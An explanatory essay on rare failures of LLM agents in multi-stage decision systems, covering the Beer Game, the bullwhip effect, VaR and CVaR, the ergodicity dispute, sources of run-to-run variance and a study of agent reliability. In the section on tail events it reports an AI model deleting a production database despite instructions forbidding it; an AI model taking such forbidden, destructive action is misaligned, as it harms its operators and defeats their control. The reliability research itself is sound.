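# Rare Failures of LLM Agents in Multi-Stage Decision Systems: Why Averages Are Not Enough and What Guarantees Would Require

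## Agents, stages and tail events

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from a probability distribution learned from a large body of writing. An LLM agent is an LLM that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses actions that take effect, such as editing a file, changing a database record or ordering stock. In much of this work one action sets up the next, which can cause reliability problems that a test on isolated questions would miss. Agents' decisions vary between runs of the same task, and linked stages can enlarge the variation. Rare runs may then account for much of the total loss, even in a system that does well on average.

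Each step of that argument could be false for a particular system. Agents might vary only in harmless ways. A chain of decisions might reduce a disturbance instead of enlarging it. Or the variation might grow but affect all runs evenly, making each somewhat worse and none disastrous. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests the argument directly by putting LLM agents in charge of a simulated supply chain, the MIT Beer Game.

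### Runs and tail events

A run is one complete execution of a system from start to end, for example one 25-week game. In a multi-stage decision system, each decision changes the situation that the same agent or other agents face later. If an agent orders too much beer in week 12, it has more stock on the way in week 13, and its supplier has a larger order to fill. An exam of a hundred separate questions is not a multi-stage decision system, because a wrong answer to one question does not change the next.

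A tail event is a run, or a single decision, whose loss lies in the rare extreme of the distribution. Anyone using the term has to choose and state a cutoff, such as the worst 1% or 5% of runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an example at the level of a single decision, in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. The paper calls safety violations a "tail phenomenon" and keeps its safety score out of the overall reliability score because averaging it with scores for other qualities would obscure rare catastrophes.

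Errors that are rare per decision can still occur in most runs. Suppose that each decision has a 1% chance of being wildly wrong, independently of the others. Four agents that each make one decision a week for 25 weeks make 100 decisions, so the chance of at least one wildly wrong decision in a run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Whether such a run also ends in the tail of total loss depends on when the bad decision occurs and how the other agents respond to it.

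### The agent as a stochastic policy

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy assigns each situation s a probability distribution over actions a, written π(a | s). The agent samples its action from that distribution. Long and colleagues treat the LLM as a stochastic policy whose input is the part of the supply chain that one player can see and whose output is that player's order.

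In an invented example, a wholesaler has 3 cases of beer in stock and an incoming order for 8. Its policy orders 8 cases with probability 0.70, 12 cases with probability 0.25 and 40 cases with probability 0.05. The expected order of 10.6 cases looks sensible, but one time in twenty the supplier receives an order for 40. That order changes every later situation in the run, and with it the distributions that later decisions come from. How far whole runs drift apart therefore depends both on the spread of each decision in a fixed situation and on where each action leads.

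The description is neutral about the origin of the randomness. It would fit a distracted human equally well.

### Measuring losses across runs

Suppose that ten runs of one system lose, in thousands of dollars, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 60.

The mean loss is 150 divided by 10, or 15, and nine of the ten runs lost less than that. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 226.2, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 15.0. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which is 1.0, or 100%. (Analysts who treat the ten runs as a sample from many more usually divide by nine when they compute the variance, which gives a coefficient of 1.06.) The coefficient has no units, so it can be used to compare a cheap system with an expensive one. Without the last run, it would be only 0.12.

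Variance is a flawed measure of danger because a loss far below the mean raises it just as much as a loss equally far above. Two other measures describe only the high losses. The 90% quantile is the smallest loss that at least 90% of the runs do not exceed, which in this list is 12. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in a given worst fraction of runs. For the worst 10% it is 60, and for the worst 20% it is the average of 12 and 60, or 36. The quantile shows where the tail starts but not how large the losses beyond that point are. If the last loss were 600 instead of 60, the 90% quantile would still be 12, while the CVaR for the worst 10% would rise to 600. Naming conventions differ, and many authors write "95% CVaR" for the average of the worst 5%.

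The worst run accounts for 60 of the 150 lost, or 40%, which is the kind of concentration we would expect from the argument about agents. But ten runs are too few to show much about the worst 1%. Long and colleagues cite work on policies that keep CVaR low, including a 2000 paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev, but their own cost table gives the mean, maximum, standard deviation and coefficient of variation over 30 runs.

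### The rules of the Beer Game

*History of the Beer Game* (Martinez-Moyano, 2024) traces the game to conversations in 1956–57 between Jay Forrester of MIT and managers at General Electric. The company's household appliance factory in Kentucky would work three shifts seven days a week in one year and lay off half its people two or three years later. The managers blamed business cycles. Forrester wrote out a simulation by hand, one line per week, with columns for employees, production, backlog and inventory, and found that the swings appeared even when customer demand stayed constant. Beer replaced appliances as the game's product in 1973.

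Four players form a supply chain: retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Customers buy from the retailer, who buys from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews the beer. Each player makes one decision a week, which is how many cases to order from the next player upstream or, for the factory, how many to brew. Orders going up the chain and beer coming down it both take time to arrive. In the prompt that Long and colleagues gave their retailer agent, an order reaches the wholesaler after one week and the beer arrives two weeks after the wholesaler ships it, so delivery takes three weeks even when the wholesaler has stock. If the wholesaler has run out, the order waits in a backlog and the delay grows.

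Each case in stock costs its holder 0.50 per week, and each case on backorder costs 1.00. A player's weekly cost is therefore

cost = 0.50 × cases in stock + 1.00 × cases on backorder

and the players share the aim of keeping the total over all four stages and all weeks as low as possible. They may not confer. Only the retailer sees what customers want, so the other three have to infer it from the orders that reach them.

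In the standard demand pattern, customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week from then on. In the version of the game in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper whose journal version followed in 1989, every stage starts with 12 cases in stock, which costs the whole chain 24 dollars a week. Experiments differ in how long the game runs, so their total costs are not comparable. Sterman stopped his games after about 36 weeks, while Long and colleagues use games of 20 and 25 weeks.

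The game is useful for studying agents because an experimenter can replay exactly the same customer demand as often as desired, which no real firm can do. Differences between runs must therefore come from the players. However, the game is very simple, with only one product and one kind of decision.

### The classical bullwhip effect

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, call it the "bullwhip effect" when orders to a supplier vary more than sales to the buyer and the distortion grows upstream. They report that Procter & Gamble saw it in distributors' orders for diapers and Hewlett-Packard in resellers' orders for printers. Sterman measured it in eleven Beer Games with 44 human players. Customer demand rose once, by 4 cases a week, and the factory's orders climbed from 4 to an average peak of 32. On average, the factory's orders had 5.5 times the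 variance of the retailer's. Teams spent about ten times as much as they would have with a simple ordering rule and well-chosen settings.

The cause has been disputed since Forrester's *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), which attributed it to the structure of the system, its delays and its ordering policies. Sterman put more weight on a mistake by his players, who tended to forget the beer already on its way to them. He estimated that they took only about a third of it into account. He compares this to a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because he is still hungry.

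Lee and colleagues reply that no mistake is needed. They start from the order-up-to rule, which restores stock on hand and on order, less backlog, to a target level each period. With a constant target, each order simply equals the last period's demand, and orders vary exactly as much as sales. Amplification enters when the conditions behind that result fail, and they name four such causes:

- demand signal processing, where buyers use recent sales to revise their forecasts and their targets
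- the rationing game, in which buyers inflate their orders because they expect a shortage
- order batching, which saves the fixed cost of ordering every period
- price variations, which reward buying ahead

They give a proof for the forecasting case. Demand follows D_t = d + ρD_{t−1} + u_t, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and u_t is random with variance σ². High demand in one week makes high demand likely the next, so a retailer who minimises expected cost will raise the target after a surge. Even with no delivery delay, the variance of the retailer's orders exceeds that of demand by 2ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, the variance of orders is 1.75 times that of demand, and a lead time of three periods raises the ratio to about 2.8. The proof assumes that the retailer can return excess stock free of charge, which few real retailers can do.

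The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence suggests that both operate. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) reports a Beer Game experiment that removed the usual operational causes and told all players the demand distribution, yet the effect persisted. Human players are also somewhat inconsistent from week to week. When Sterman replaced his players with rules fitted to their own behaviour, which removed this inconsistency, costs fell by about 5%. That saving is small compared with the tenfold excess, most of which came from consistent errors.

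The classical bullwhip effect concerns variance in orders over the weeks of a single game, whereas the argument about LLM agents concerns variance in orders for the same week across repeated runs. A chain that placed the same wildly swinging orders in every run would show a severe classical bullwhip but no variation between runs. Long and colleagues introduce the term "agent bullwhip" for the growth of run-to-run variance from stage to stage or over time.

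### Stability, validity and containment

A "reliable" chain of agents can mean any of three guarantees, and a system can satisfy one while failing the others.

Stability means that if no agent's order differs from the intended one by more than some amount, then stocks, backlogs and orders stay within a limit that depends on that amount. For example, a chain is stable if each stage passes on half of any surplus order, so that a surplus of 16 cases at the retailer shrinks to 2 by the time it reaches the factory.

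Validity under changed conditions means that a system still performs well when the world differs from the test. If four agents in a supply chain always order exactly 8 cases a week and customers buy 8 a week, nothing varies and the chain looks perfect. If demand rises to 10, the retailer eventually runs out of stock, and its backlog then grows by 2 cases every week without limit.

Containment means that one stage's failure does not cause the others to fail. Suppose the wholesaler's agent stops ordering. The retailer soon runs out of beer, while the distributor and the factory, which are working normally, hold stock that nobody orders. A stability guarantee for small ordering errors does not protect against this, because stopping entirely is a large error. A second wholesaler would contain the failure, even in a chain whose orders normally swing widely.

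Rabanser and colleagues' scheme only partly overlaps with these guarantees. It divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong. Robustness is the closest to validity. It is the success rate under altered conditions, such as tool errors or reworded instructions, divided by the success rate under the original conditions and capped at 1. The metrics score agents task by task, so they do not measure how failures spread from one agent to another. A robustness score also reflects only the alterations that someone tested, whereas a guarantee must specify the whole class of conditions it covers.

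## When a good average hides unacceptable losses

System A loses 100 on every run. System B loses 90 with probability 0.999 and 10,090 with probability 0.001. Both have a mean loss of 100, because 0.999 × 90 + 0.001 × 10,090 = 100. An owner who knows these figures can decide whether an occasional loss of 10,090 is tolerable, but an evaluator usually has to work from a sample of runs.

Suppose she tests each system 30 times, the number of runs behind each row of Long and colleagues' cost table. The chance that B never fails is 0.999³⁰, or about 0.97. All 30 runs then cost 90, and B looks 10% cheaper than A. The standard deviation and the coefficient of variation are both zero, so these usual measures of spread don't reveal the risk. In the other 3% of cases, B nearly always fails exactly once, which raises its average to 423. No sample of 30 runs can give an average between 90 and 423. The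 sample mean is unbiased, since it would average 100 over many such tests, but about 97% of those tests would understate the cost.

### When the mean is enough

B's owner would need only the mean if she ran the system very often, if the losses were independent, bounded and small compared with her resources, and if she were risk-neutral. A risk-neutral owner is indifferent between a certain loss of 100 and a gamble with an average loss of 100.

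The standard deviation of a single run of B is about 316. For the average of n independent runs it falls to 316/√n, which is 10 for a thousand runs and 0.3 for a million. An owner with a million runs a year would pay close to 100 million with either system, so she has little reason to prefer one. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers may have enough runs for its costs to average out in this way, even though none of its customers does.

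Some losses are large enough to put a firm out of business. Suppose a small firm starts with capital of 5,000 and receives 110 in revenue from each run. Both systems have an expected profit of 10 per run, and with A the firm is never at risk of bankruptcy. With B it makes 20 on an ordinary run and loses 9,980 on a failed one, a loss it cannot cover until 249 ordinary runs have built up its capital. The chance of a failure before then is 22%. Later profits would make up for the loss on average, but the firm would go bankrupt before it could collect them. Safety regulators tend to limit the probability of such events directly. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

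Losses can also multiply, because each outcome sets the stake for the next. *The ergodicity problem in economics* (Peters, 2019) gives the example of a coin toss that increases a player's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% per toss. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who gets equal numbers of each loses about 5% per toss. If players start with $100, their average wealth after 100 tosses is about $13,150, because a few of them win enormous amounts. The median player has about 52 cents, and only about 14% of players have made any money.

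Independence between runs matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose that B's failures come from a faulty model update, which on one day in a thousand hits all of that day's 1,000 runs at once. Each run still has a mean cost of 100, but the day's bill is 90,000 on an ordinary day and 10.09 million on the bad one, so spreading the work over 1,000 runs has not reduced the risk. Even weak dependence limits how much averaging can help. If every pair of runs has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average cost cannot fall below about 32, however many runs there are. Agents built on the same LLM probably share some of its weaknesses, so independence is a strong assumption.

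### Heavy tails and the one big jump

B's worst loss is at least bounded and easy to state. A loss distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a loss above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which

P(L > x) = x⁻ᵏ for x ≥ 1

and a smaller k means a heavier tail. The mean is finite only if k is above 1, and the variance only if k is above 2. With k = 1.5 the mean loss is 3 but the variance is infinite, so the 1/√n rule no longer applies. The typical error of the sample mean then shrinks like n^(−1/3), and a tenfold gain in precision takes 1,000 times as many runs instead of 100 times. With k = 1.1 it takes a hundred billion times as many.

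Some distributions have no finite mean. Peters recalls a gamble that Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713, which gave rise to the St Petersburg paradox. In its usual form, turned here into a loss, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 1 if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. Each of the infinitely many possibilities adds one half to the mean (½ × 1, ¼ × 2, ⅛ × 4), so the mean is infinite. Every actual sample still has a finite average, typically about 6 after a thousand runs and about 11 after a million. No real firm can lose an infinite amount, but if bankruptcy caps the loss at 2³⁰, about a billion, the mean is 16 and a thousand runs will still typically average about 6.

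Sums of independent heavy-tailed losses have what probabilists call the "one big jump" property. For the usual heavy-tailed families, including the Pareto, and for large x,

P(L₁ + … + Lₙ > x) ≈ n × P(L > x)

and the right-hand side is roughly the chance that the largest single loss exceeds x by itself. In other words, when the total is enormous, one loss usually accounts for nearly all of it. With light tails a very bad total tends to come from many moderately bad losses. If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall, but if they have a combined fortune of a hundred million dollars, one of them probably owns almost everything.

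If 100 independent runs have Pareto losses with k = 1.5, their expected total loss is 300. The chance that the total exceeds 1,300 is about 0.3%, nearly the same as the chance that at least one run loses more than 1,000. B's losses are bounded, so they are not strictly heavy-tailed, but they follow the same pattern. If 30 runs of B lose more than 10,000 in total, the odds are about 68 to 1 that a single failed run is responsible.

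When losses are heavy-tailed, an analyst who drops outliers before averaging may discard most of the loss she set out to measure. We need data to tell whether the losses of LLM agents are heavy-tailed, but linked decisions can produce heavy tails even when each error is small.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

In finance the quantile of a loss distribution is called value at risk, or VaR. At a confidence level α, such as 0.99,

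VaR_α = the smallest z for which P(L ≤ z) ≥ α

and CVaR_α is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. For the two systems the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| 95% VaR | 100 | 90 |
| 99% VaR | 100 | 90 |
| 99.9% VaR | 100 | 90 |
| 95% CVaR | 100 | 290 |
| 99% CVaR | 100 | 1,090 |
| 99.9% CVaR | 100 | 10,090 |

By VaR, B looks safer than A at all three levels. But if the level rises even slightly above 99.9%, B's VaR jumps from 90 to 10,090. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, criticise VaR for this kind of instability and because it does not depend on the size of the losses beyond the threshold.

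B's CVaR at the 99% level is the average loss over its worst 1% of runs. These consist of the failures, which make up 0.1% of all runs, and another 0.9% with a loss of 90, so the average is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10,090 = 1,090. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least VaR. B's VaR is 90 and every run loses at least that much, so this definition averages over all runs and gives 100, which hides the failures. Requiring the loss to be strictly above VaR gives 10,090, which is too high. Rockafellar and Uryasev's general definition splits the block of runs with a loss of exactly 90, so that only the worst 1% of all runs enters the average. Any analysis of a finite set of simulated runs has to deal with such blocks.

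In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, had already given a formula that avoids having to find VaR first:

CVaR_α = min over z of { z + E[max(L − z, 0)] / (1 − α) }

One can read z as money set aside in advance and the second term as a penalty on losses that exceed it. For B at the 99% level, setting aside nothing gives 100/0.01 = 10,000. Setting aside 90 gives 90 + (0.001 × 10,000)/0.01 = 1,090, and setting aside more raises the total. The minimum, 1,090, is the CVaR, and the z that achieves it, 90, is the VaR. In practice, an analyst replaces the expectation with an average over simulated runs and searches for the system settings with the lowest CVaR, often by linear programming.

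Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and call a measure with all four coherent. Stated for losses, they are:

- monotonicity: a system that never costs more than another has no higher risk
- translation invariance: adding a certain cost c raises the risk by exactly c
- positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk
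- subadditivity: the risk of two systems together is at most the sum of their separate risks

CVaR has all four properties, while VaR can violate subadditivity. Suppose a firm runs independent copies of B and tracks the 99% VaR of their combined cost. With ten copies, the chance of no failure is just above 99%, and the VaR is 900. An eleventh copy lowers that chance to just below 99%, and the VaR rises to 10,990, although the separate VaRs add up to only 990. A manager who set a limit for each copy and added the limits up would badly underestimate the total. The CVaR of the eleven copies is about 11,045, which is below the sum of their separate CVaRs, 11,990.

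According to Daníelsson, whose paper first circulated in 2005 as a case for VaR, banks and their regulators nevertheless preferred VaR to subadditive measures, mainly because it needs less data and is easier to check against later results. The amount of data also matters for agents, because a 99% CVaR averages over the worst 1% of runs, which a small test is most likely to miss. When 30 runs of B show no failure, the CVaR calculated from them is 90 at any level.

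CVaR also does not specify which loss to measure. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) argue in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* that risk over several periods raises new issues, such as information that arrives along the way and may call for monitoring before the end. In a supply chain, the CVaR of the final cost would not reveal that the firm ran out of cash in week 12 if the run recovered by week 25.

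### The objection from expected utility

An economist may reply that this machinery is unnecessary. Föllmer and Weber's *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures* explains that if someone's preferences obey the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) or Savage (1954), they can be represented by an expected utility E[u(X)], where u gives the value of each outcome to that person. On this view, the comparison of A and B went wrong because it averaged dollars, and the mean loss would be enough to make the decision if the loss accounted for bankruptcy and everything else that matters.

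The objection works well when the probabilities are known. Suppose B's owner has logarithmic utility, which means that each halving of her wealth hurts equally. If she has a million, she should regard one run of B as equivalent to a certain cost of 100.05. The equivalent cost rises to 104 if she has 20,000, and to 159 if she has 10,100, when a failure would leave her with 10. Averaging utility instead of cost therefore accounts for the danger of ruin without using CVaR.

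Choosing the right quantity takes judgement. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. Low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. The two are equally safe only if four low-severity violations are as bad as one high-severity violation. The metrics also report frequency and severity separately, so a reader can tell the agents apart.

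A more serious difficulty is that a few runs are not enough to learn the mean, however well the loss is specified. If 30 runs of B all cost 90, their average utility is the utility of paying 90, whatever the utility function. The more cautious the owner, the more her valuation depends on failures she has not seen. The chance of failure contributes 10 of the 100 that B costs the risk-neutral owner, and 69 of the 159 for the owner with 10,100.

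Expected utility theorists can answer that a rational person starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how often B fails, and updates it on the evidence. Suppose she knows what a failure costs and at first considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After 30 clean runs, her estimate of the failure probability is 1/32, which puts B's expected cost at about 403, so she rejects it. If she instead starts with evidence equivalent to one failure in a thousand earlier runs, her estimate of the cost stays close to 100. Both calculations are valid and use the same 30 runs, so the difference comes entirely from the priors. She can use the theory to combine what she knows, but she needs another source of information about rare failures.

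CVaR can also be read as a response to the same difficulty. Föllmer and Weber note that relaxing the classical axioms leads to coherent or, more generally, convex risk measures, which express an aversion to being wrong about the model. The 99% CVaR is the highest possible mean cost if each outcome may be up to 100 times as likely as stated. For B, this raises the failure probability from 0.001 to 0.1 and gives the 1,090 in the table. This gives some protection if the failure probability is underestimated, but none if it is estimated as zero, because 100 times zero is still zero.

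The objection is therefore correct about what to compute, but it does not make the average from a small test reliable. CVaR estimated from the same test is no more reliable. Its only advantage here is that anyone who reports it has to say which part of the distribution the data must cover.

### The ergodicity dispute

Peters argues, more radically, that economics has been averaging over the wrong thing since the seventeenth century. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time in a single history equals its expected value across all possible histories. Wealth in his coin game is not ergodic, since its expected value grows by 5% per toss while almost every player is eventually ruined. He argues that an expected value describes many people who pool their winnings, not a single player, who has only one history and can't use gains from others to offset his losses.

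Peters proposes finding the growth rate that suits the process and maximising its average over time. If gains and losses add, the growth rate is the change in wealth per unit of time. If they multiply, it is the change in the logarithm of wealth per unit of time. In the coin game, that logarithm falls by about 0.05 per toss on average, so the player should refuse. Daniel Bernoulli reached the same conclusion in 1738 by assuming that the usefulness of money is logarithmic. Peters instead derives the logarithm from the way gains and losses multiply, without assuming anything about the gambler's psychology.

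In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reject the charge that expected utility theory needs parallel universes or ergodicity. They write that the theory ranks probability distributions and can apply to a choice one person makes only once, so nobody has to receive the average. They add that Peters's own theory relies on an ergodicity assumption to equate the time average of growth with its expected value.

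They also argue against using growth rate as a goal, with an example that starts from $10,000 and lasts three rounds. One option divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves practically nothing. The other multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 in each round, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^(−200,000). This second option ends at $10 million with a probability above 0.999, and virtually everyone would choose it. Yet its average growth rate is far lower, because the logarithm turns a one-in-ten-thousand wipe-out into a huge negative number. Average wealth has the opposite problem in the coin game, where it gives too much weight to a few huge gains.

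Some experimental evidence comes from neuroscientists in Copenhagen led by Oliver Hulme. Participants received about $150 and made 312 choices between gambles with fixed dollar amounts. On another occasion, they made 312 choices between gambles with fixed proportions of their wealth. The fitted utility functions differed between the two settings, which Peters takes as support for his theory, but the experiment does not settle much. Doctor and colleagues object that the experimenters carried out only 10 randomly chosen rounds from each set of 312 and kept final outcomes between 0 and about $560, so the gambles were not truly additive or multiplicative. The analysis also treated each choice as if it were the only one, even though participants were paid only on the final result.

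The economists have the stronger theoretical argument, because expected utility applied to wealth after the last toss can reject the coin game without appealing to ergodicity. But Peters's arithmetic is correct, and it matters to anyone who averages the gains or losses of single steps and assumes that a long run will look similar. An evaluation of a multi-stage system should measure the loss at the end of the whole run and account for any point at which the operation would have had to stop.

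## Why the same agent decides differently on the same task

Rare, costly runs often begin with a decision that differs from the agent's usual one. In the same situation, an LLM agent may order 8 cases of beer today and 40 tomorrow because of random sampling, rounding in the computer's arithmetic or a small change in wording. How much these factors matter depends on the agent's policy, which may strongly favour one action or be almost evenly split.

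### Random sampling of tokens

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, which the operator can often set. Suppose an agent is writing its order and has only two possible tokens, "8" with a logit of 2 and "12" with a logit of 1. It writes 8 with probability 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the program skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

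The model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including the tokens it has already generated. One unusual word early in the agent's reasoning can therefore change an order it places several hundred tokens later.

### Numerical differences at temperature zero

Greedy decoding would make an agent repeatable if the computer always produced the same logits, but often it does not. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect a sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on its scheduling and on the batch size (the number of requests the server handles together). An agent's answer may therefore depend on how busy the server is. Rabanser and colleagues, citing work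 at Thinking Machines Lab, attribute the variation that remains at temperature zero to these causes.

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to such tiny differences inside two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They shifted the numerical representation of a prompt in very small steps and compared the model's internal state after each one. Most steps changed nothing because rounding absorbed them, but a few caused a sudden jump in that state because the network's layers amplified the difference.

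A jump is unlikely to change the output when one token is well ahead. On ordinary prompts, the leading token was ahead by 0.5 to 1.0 logits on average, and the tiny shifts hardly reduced that lead. The experimenters then altered the representation of the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost tied. Across a grid of further shifts no larger than 10⁻⁸, about 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens. The near-tie was artificial, so 16% is not a rate to expect in practice. But agents write a lot of text. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a run of 5,000 tokens would have a 39% chance of differing from an earlier run. Many of these differences would only replace a phrase with a synonym.

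### Sensitivity to wording

Two people rarely phrase a request the same way. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with abbreviations, typos and missing words, while keeping all the original information. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's dashboard, the robustness scores for these paraphrases range from 0.76 to 0.96 across 15 agents. With a score of 0.85, an agent that succeeds on 80% of the original tasks would succeed on 68% of the paraphrased ones. Ordinary variation between runs explains some of the shortfall, because the score is capped at 1, so chance losses are counted but chance gains that would take it above 1 are not.

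A firm can avoid part of this problem by sending its agents a fixed template, but the stock levels and past orders in it still change every week.

### Uncertainty in the policy itself

In many situations, an agent can reason its way to several different actions. For example, the wholesaler with an incoming order for 8 cases might order 8 to replace what the retailer asked for, 12 because it predicts that demand will keep rising, or 40 because it overlooks the beer already on its way. A random draw, a rounding error or a changed word can determine which line of reasoning the agent follows in a given run if the policy gives each a substantial probability.

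Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) removes the variation between runs, but the agent may not choose its most probable action, because it picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose the agent's reasoning can open in three ways, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The first opening always leads to an order of 40, and the other two always lead to an order of 8. With sampling, the agent orders 8 in 60% of runs. With greedy decoding, it takes the first opening and orders 40 every time, which is the worse decision. Majority voting over several sampled answers would usually choose 8.

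This is why policy uncertainty matters most for any remedy. Zero temperature, repeatable arithmetic and fixed wording can make an agent give the same answer to an identical prompt. But next week's prompt will have different numbers, and if the top two openings are nearly tied, a small change may reverse their order and move the agent from 40 cases to 8. A lasting remedy has to make the policy rank a good action first by a wide margin, or catch bad actions before they take effect.

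Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, give a formula that separates uncertainty within a round from movement of the policy between rounds. An agent chooses action A with probability p in one round and q in the next. If the two draws are independent, the chance that it switches action is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures drift in the policy, and the other two measure uncertainty about the action in each round. An agent with p = q = 0.9 switches 18% of the time, entirely because of uncertainty. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the agent switches 82% of the time, and drift accounts for 64 of those percentage points. Greedy decoding would remove the uncertainty but would make the second agent switch every time.

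In one experiment, four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played ten-round, two-player games at a temperature of 0.8, with 19,200 pairs in all. Without communication, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time. Independent draws from fixed probabilities would change the action at most half the time, so sampling alone can't explain the result. Most of the excess came from two models that alternated almost mechanically. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action at every opportunity in 91.5% of its games, and it usually alternated even in Harmony, where one action has the higher payoff whatever the partner does.

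Switching fell to 18.9% when each player could first send the other a single non-binding sentence. It fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Messages significantly increased switching in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing. In replays with Qwen, messages reduced both uncertainty and drift. An agent that alternates strictly within a game may still play the same sequence in every run.

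### Success once and success every time

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails unpredictably on every task or always fails on the same few. Two other measures help to tell these cases apart. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k tries succeed, and the makers of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, introduced it to expose inconsistency. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

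pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds in 90% of independent tries at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%, but its chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Pass@8 is the right measure for a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works, while an airline whose agent has to handle the same request correctly for eight customers needs pass^8. To reach a pass^8 of 99%, the agent would need to succeed in 99.87% of tries.

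This calculation requires runs of the same task to be independent. If the agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its average is also 90%, but both measures equal 90% for every k.

### The Princeton reliability study

The final version of Rabanser and colleagues' study, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, and the dashboard lists no newer model. The team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 when it described the update.

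The team tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The team kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. The protocol calls for five runs of each task in its original form and five paraphrases. In further runs, a program injects faults such as timeouts into tool calls with a probability of 20%. The temperature is zero except for reasoning models, whose providers do not let users set it.

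The formula for outcome consistency over N tasks is

C = (1/N) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs have the same outcome, 0.36 for a split of four to one and 0.04 for a split of three to two. (An error in the preprint's formula gave every split a score of zero.) Few runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. If success on a task is a coin toss, the score over five runs averages 0.2 instead of 0.

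Outcome consistency is modest for all 15 agents, from 0.55 to 0.87 on the dashboard. Agents repeat the kinds of action they take more reliably than the order in which they take them, a pattern the team calls "what but not when". Token use and computing time also vary widely between runs, especially on GAIA. Not all of this variation is decision noise, because GAIA agents browse a changing web and τ-bench agents talk to a simulated customer whose replies may differ.

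In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with injected faults and with renamed or reformatted data, and differed mainly in their sensitivity to paraphrase. The fault test was easier than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also makes up to three attempts to recover from it, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent.

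To measure predictability, the team asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration, the match between average confidence and actual success, has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its operator can't use those ratings to decide which results to check.

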